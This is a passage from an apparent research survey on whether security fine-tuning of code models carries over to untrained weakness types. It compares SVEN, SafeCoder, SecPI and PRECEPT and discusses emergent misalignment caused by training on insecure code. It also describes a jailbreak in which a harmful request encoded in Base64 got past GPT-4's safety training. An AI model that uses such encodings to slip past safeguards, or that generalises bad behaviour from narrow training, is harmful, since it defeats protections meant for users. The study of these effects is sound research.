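The training methods may explain part of the gap. SVEN's "vulnerable" prefix was also trained to write flawed code, yet it had little effect on untrained weakness types. Its training set was small, and its loss penalised changes outside the edited tokens. Betley and colleagues trained a much larger model on complete answers, with no such penalty, and found that 500 distinct examples produced less misalignment than 6,000. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that penalising changes in other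 subjects can keep a model's bad medical advice from spreading, and that without the penalty, training tends to produce general misalignment. Methods designed to leave the rest of the model unchanged may therefore limit the spread of good behaviour as well as bad. SafeCoder has no such penalty and still showed almost no transfer, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation.

No experiment has yet measured both whether the effects of security tuning carry over to new weakness types and whether the tuning changes a model's behavior outside code. SVEN's models were not asked general questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, which would have made little sense for a small code-completion model. Betley and colleagues checked that their tuned models wrote insecure code on held-out requests, but did not report whether this extended to weakness types absent from the training examples.

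### Three readings of the transfer results

In *Jailbroken*, a study of prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) used the term "mismatched generalization" for the gap between what a model can do and what its safety training covers. In one example, a harmful request is written in Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64 in pretraining, but its safety training had apparently used ordinary language, so it could understand the request and failed to refuse it.

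*SecCoder* applied the idea to code in 2024, arguing that the problem should be more common there because the CWE lists over 600 kinds of weakness and security datasets cover few of them. Its experiment doesn't test this, because the examples it retrieves come from the same weakness types as the test prompts. The argument is still plausible, and the problem is in one way worse for code, because a jailbreak requires someone to look for inputs that safety training didn't cover, whereas an ordinary request for a log function or a file upload can be one by accident.

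The size of the gap depends on what narrow training teaches. One possibility is that it teaches a list of fixes. This would fit SafeCoder's lack of improvement on weakness types outside its training, SVEN's failure on XPath, and the agents in Guo and colleagues' study that could repeat a repair on a variant of the same problem but not on a different problem. If so, safety training covers only the cases in its data and similar ones, and the only way to extend protection is to train on more cases. A developer who trains a model against a dozen named harms should then expect little protection against others.

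A more hopeful reading is that training teaches a disposition if the examples show the reason for the safe choice. A pair of programs that differ in one call doesn't show why the second is better. SecPI's examples do show the reason, which may be why its gains extended to another weakness family and other languages. Betley and colleagues' educational control also supports the principle, since a stated reason changed what the model learned from the same insecure code. If this reading is right, safety training can extend as far as the model's own knowledge, and mismatched generalization comes partly from training on answers without reasons.

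But reasons alone may not be enough. PRECEPT's principles state when a rule applies and what to check, yet they added almost nothing to the published versions in the one test on unshared weakness types. The comparison with SecPI is loose because PRECEPT's principles were supplied in a prompt, not used as training data. SecPI's cross-family result is also uncertain.

The studies may also be too small to favour either reading. SafeCoder's and DeepGuard's transfer tests had 15 scenarios or fewer, and the gains of *RESCUE* and SecureVibe on untrained types amount to ten tasks or fewer. With samples this small, a true gain of five points and no gain would often produce similar results. This concern is weakest for SafeCoder, where Li and colleagues' larger re-test agreed with the original result, and strongest for the claims about repositories.

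The readings can each be right about different models, since a disposition to write secure code helps only a model that has security knowledge. If so, the same narrow training would generalize further in a stronger model, although the gap also grows whenever a model gains abilities that its safety data don't cover.

Secure coding may also be a harder test of narrow safety training than refusing harmful requests. A model has to recognise the danger, know the remedy and still write a working program, whereas refusal mainly requires recognising that a request is harmful. Narrowly trained refusals could therefore carry over better than secure coding habits, but none of these security studies tests that.
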